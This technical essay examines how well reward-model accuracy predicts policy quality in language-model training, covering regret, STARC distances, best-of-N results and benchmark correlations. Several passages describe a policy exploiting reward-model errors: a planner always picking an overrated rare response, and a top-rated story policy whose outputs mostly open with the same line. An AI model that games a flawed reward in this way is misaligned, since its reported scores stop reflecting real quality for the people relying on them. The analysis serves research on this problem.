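For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt. That constant can't be inferred from people's comparisons, because the standard choice model depends only on the difference between two scores. However, an exact planner chooses the same response whatever the constant is.

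### Four plans and six comparisons

Suppose four plans have true values of 10, 4, 3 and 2. One reward model swaps the top two in its ranking, and another ranks the best plan first but reverses the order of the other three.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs in the right order | Plan chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the top two | 4, 10, 3, 2 | 5 of 6 | Second | 6 | 18 |
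| Reverses the other three | 10, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 6 | First | 0 | 0 |

A developer who picks the reward model that ranks more pairs correctly loses 6, whereas picking the less accurate model would lose nothing. SPO+ puts the two models in the right order, but computing it requires the plans' true values.

With the first reward model, we should ask a person to compare the two plans it scores highest, whose true values are 4 and 10. If people follow the standard choice model with these true values as scores, they pick the better plan 99.8% of the time, so a single answer would probably reveal the model's mistake.

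By contrast, a person comparing the plans worth 4 and 3 picks the better one only 73% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 answers would raise this to about 95%, but the result could not change the choice while the best plan is available. As with buying labels for routes, a comparison is useful only if it could change the decision. If the answers are reliable, three comparisons are enough to find the best of four plans by comparing the winner so far with a new plan each time.

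The ignored pairs matter if the options change. If the best plan were unavailable, the second reward model would pick the plan worth 2 and lose 2 relative to the best remaining plan, while the first would lose nothing.

### What comparisons leave out

Liu points out that the simplest form of decision-focused training, which minimizes the true cost of each chosen decision, requires fully observed costs. People's choices don't reveal those costs. Developers could use an estimated reward in SPO+, but training would then fit the estimate's errors too. As with partly observed travel times, the planner could usually use an estimate good enough for this directly.

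Comparisons can also hide how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of people get 2 units more value from response A than from B, and the other 40% get 10 units more from B. On average, B is better by 2.8 units. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores A higher by 0.41. More comparisons of this kind would not correct the reward model. SPO+ produced the same error with skewed travel times.

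A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the response the policy chooses. Suppose a rare response makes up 1% of the data, and the reward model scores it 1 too high but scores everything else correctly. The average squared error is only 0.01, but if the inflated score is the highest, an exact planner always picks the rare response and can lose almost 1 in true reward. In 2024, Fluri and co-authors called this an error-regret mismatch. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

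*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related limit for learning from a fixed dataset. For every learning method, some true reward forces regret of order √(Cε), where ε is the best available model's error in approximating the true reward and C measures how poorly the data may cover the relevant policies. More data shrinks a second term in the limit but not this one. In the rare-response example, the planner picks the response 100 times as often as it appears in the data. Taking C as 100 and ε as 0.01 makes √(Cε) equal to 1, the size of the error in that response's score.

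Language-model training also differs from exact planning because it usually penalizes the policy for straying from the original model. The best policy then picks each response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r̂/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and two responses that were equally likely at first, a score gap of 1 makes the policy pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Doubling both scores raises this to 88%, so the scale of the rewards now matters. The policy also changes smoothly with the scores instead of jumping between corners, which removes the zero gradients that made surrogate losses necessary, though the true reward is still unknown.

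### Distances between rewards

Developers often use one reward model for several policies or tasks, but good results with one policy don't guarantee good results with another. Predictors have the same problem when the available options change. A distance between reward functions can cover every policy at once, but the ordinary distance between two reward vectors is a poor choice. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

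STARC distances, introduced by Skalse and colleagues, correct for this. The calculation removes any difference due to shaping or redistribution, divides each reward by its overall size, and then measures the distance between the results. For the four plans, one version subtracts the average score, scales the scores to length 1 and takes the ordinary distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. The reward model that swaps the top two plans is 1.36 from the true reward, and the one that reverses the other three is 0.45 away. The second distance isn't zero because it also reflects mistakes among the plans that weren't chosen.

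Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance between the learned and true rewards gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. If someone switches from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high, the loss in true value is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the range of true policy values. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

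They also tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures that correct for shaping but not for redistribution. In a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71, so the order was right but the values were unreliable.

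Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, so they are useful for proofs and for experiments in which the researcher wrote the reward. A developer who has only human comparisons can't compute them.

### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

Developers could train a policy on a reward model and check the result instead of measuring the model's accuracy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020), which introduced EPIC, points out that if the policy is bad, this check doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to optimize it.

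Best-of-N sampling largely avoids this problem. A language model generates N responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score, so it optimizes exactly over a short list. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here. For *RewardBench 2*, researchers tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, using 16 responses per prompt. In the benchmark itself, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. For most questions, its result therefore depends on whether the best response ranks first, as regret does in the four-plan example, and not on the order of the rest.

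*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmark accuracy with the results of best-of-N sampling and of training policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *R-Align* (2026) and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies on the reward models they scored. The table shows how closely accuracy on each benchmark tracked the quality of the resulting responses.

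| Benchmark | How the reward was used | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best of N | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO training | 0.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | Within 0.32 of zero |
| CARE | Reinforcement learning | Above 0.77 |

Some of the low correlations are weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. The rank correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers ranked six reward models. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. On HelpSteer3, the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

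The last two rows come from the same 17 reward models, all used to train the same starting policy. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, barely correlated with the training results, while accuracy on CARE correlated with them strongly. Accuracy can therefore be a good guide to training results, but this can depend heavily on the choice of test questions.

When a policy is trained by gradient steps, a response's effect also depends on how likely the policy already is to produce it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measured reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among responses the current policy tends to give. With six reward models and a small language model, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, and an average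 of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure partly reflects the experiment's design, because one of the six was the true reward with its gaps deliberately shrunk. The "true" reward was also a reward model, used in place of people.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that some reward errors even speed up training. In their simplest model, the training algorithm raises a response's logit, the number that sets its probability, at a rate of

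(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.372 and the best one's at 0.0144, so the policy moves toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the same as the worst ones, the mediocre response's logit falls and the best one's rises, so the error helps the policy reach the best response sooner.

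Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to move the policy toward those responses. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.56 can't be distinguished from zero for any single language model.

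*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct test of accuracy against policy quality. It compares language models trained to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A larger model, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, served as a proxy for human preferences. The reasoning judges agreed with this model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size tested.

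The researchers then used the judges to train policies that write stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge received the higher peak rating from the larger model. In five, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the comparisons used to compute the ratings. A reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than its final version, with 82.3%. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy it trained.

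The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so writing out the reasoning may not be the cause. The larger model was also a verdict-only judge, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two of the settings, it chose the verdict-only side's story in only 42 of 80 comparisons. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated policy opened with the same line.
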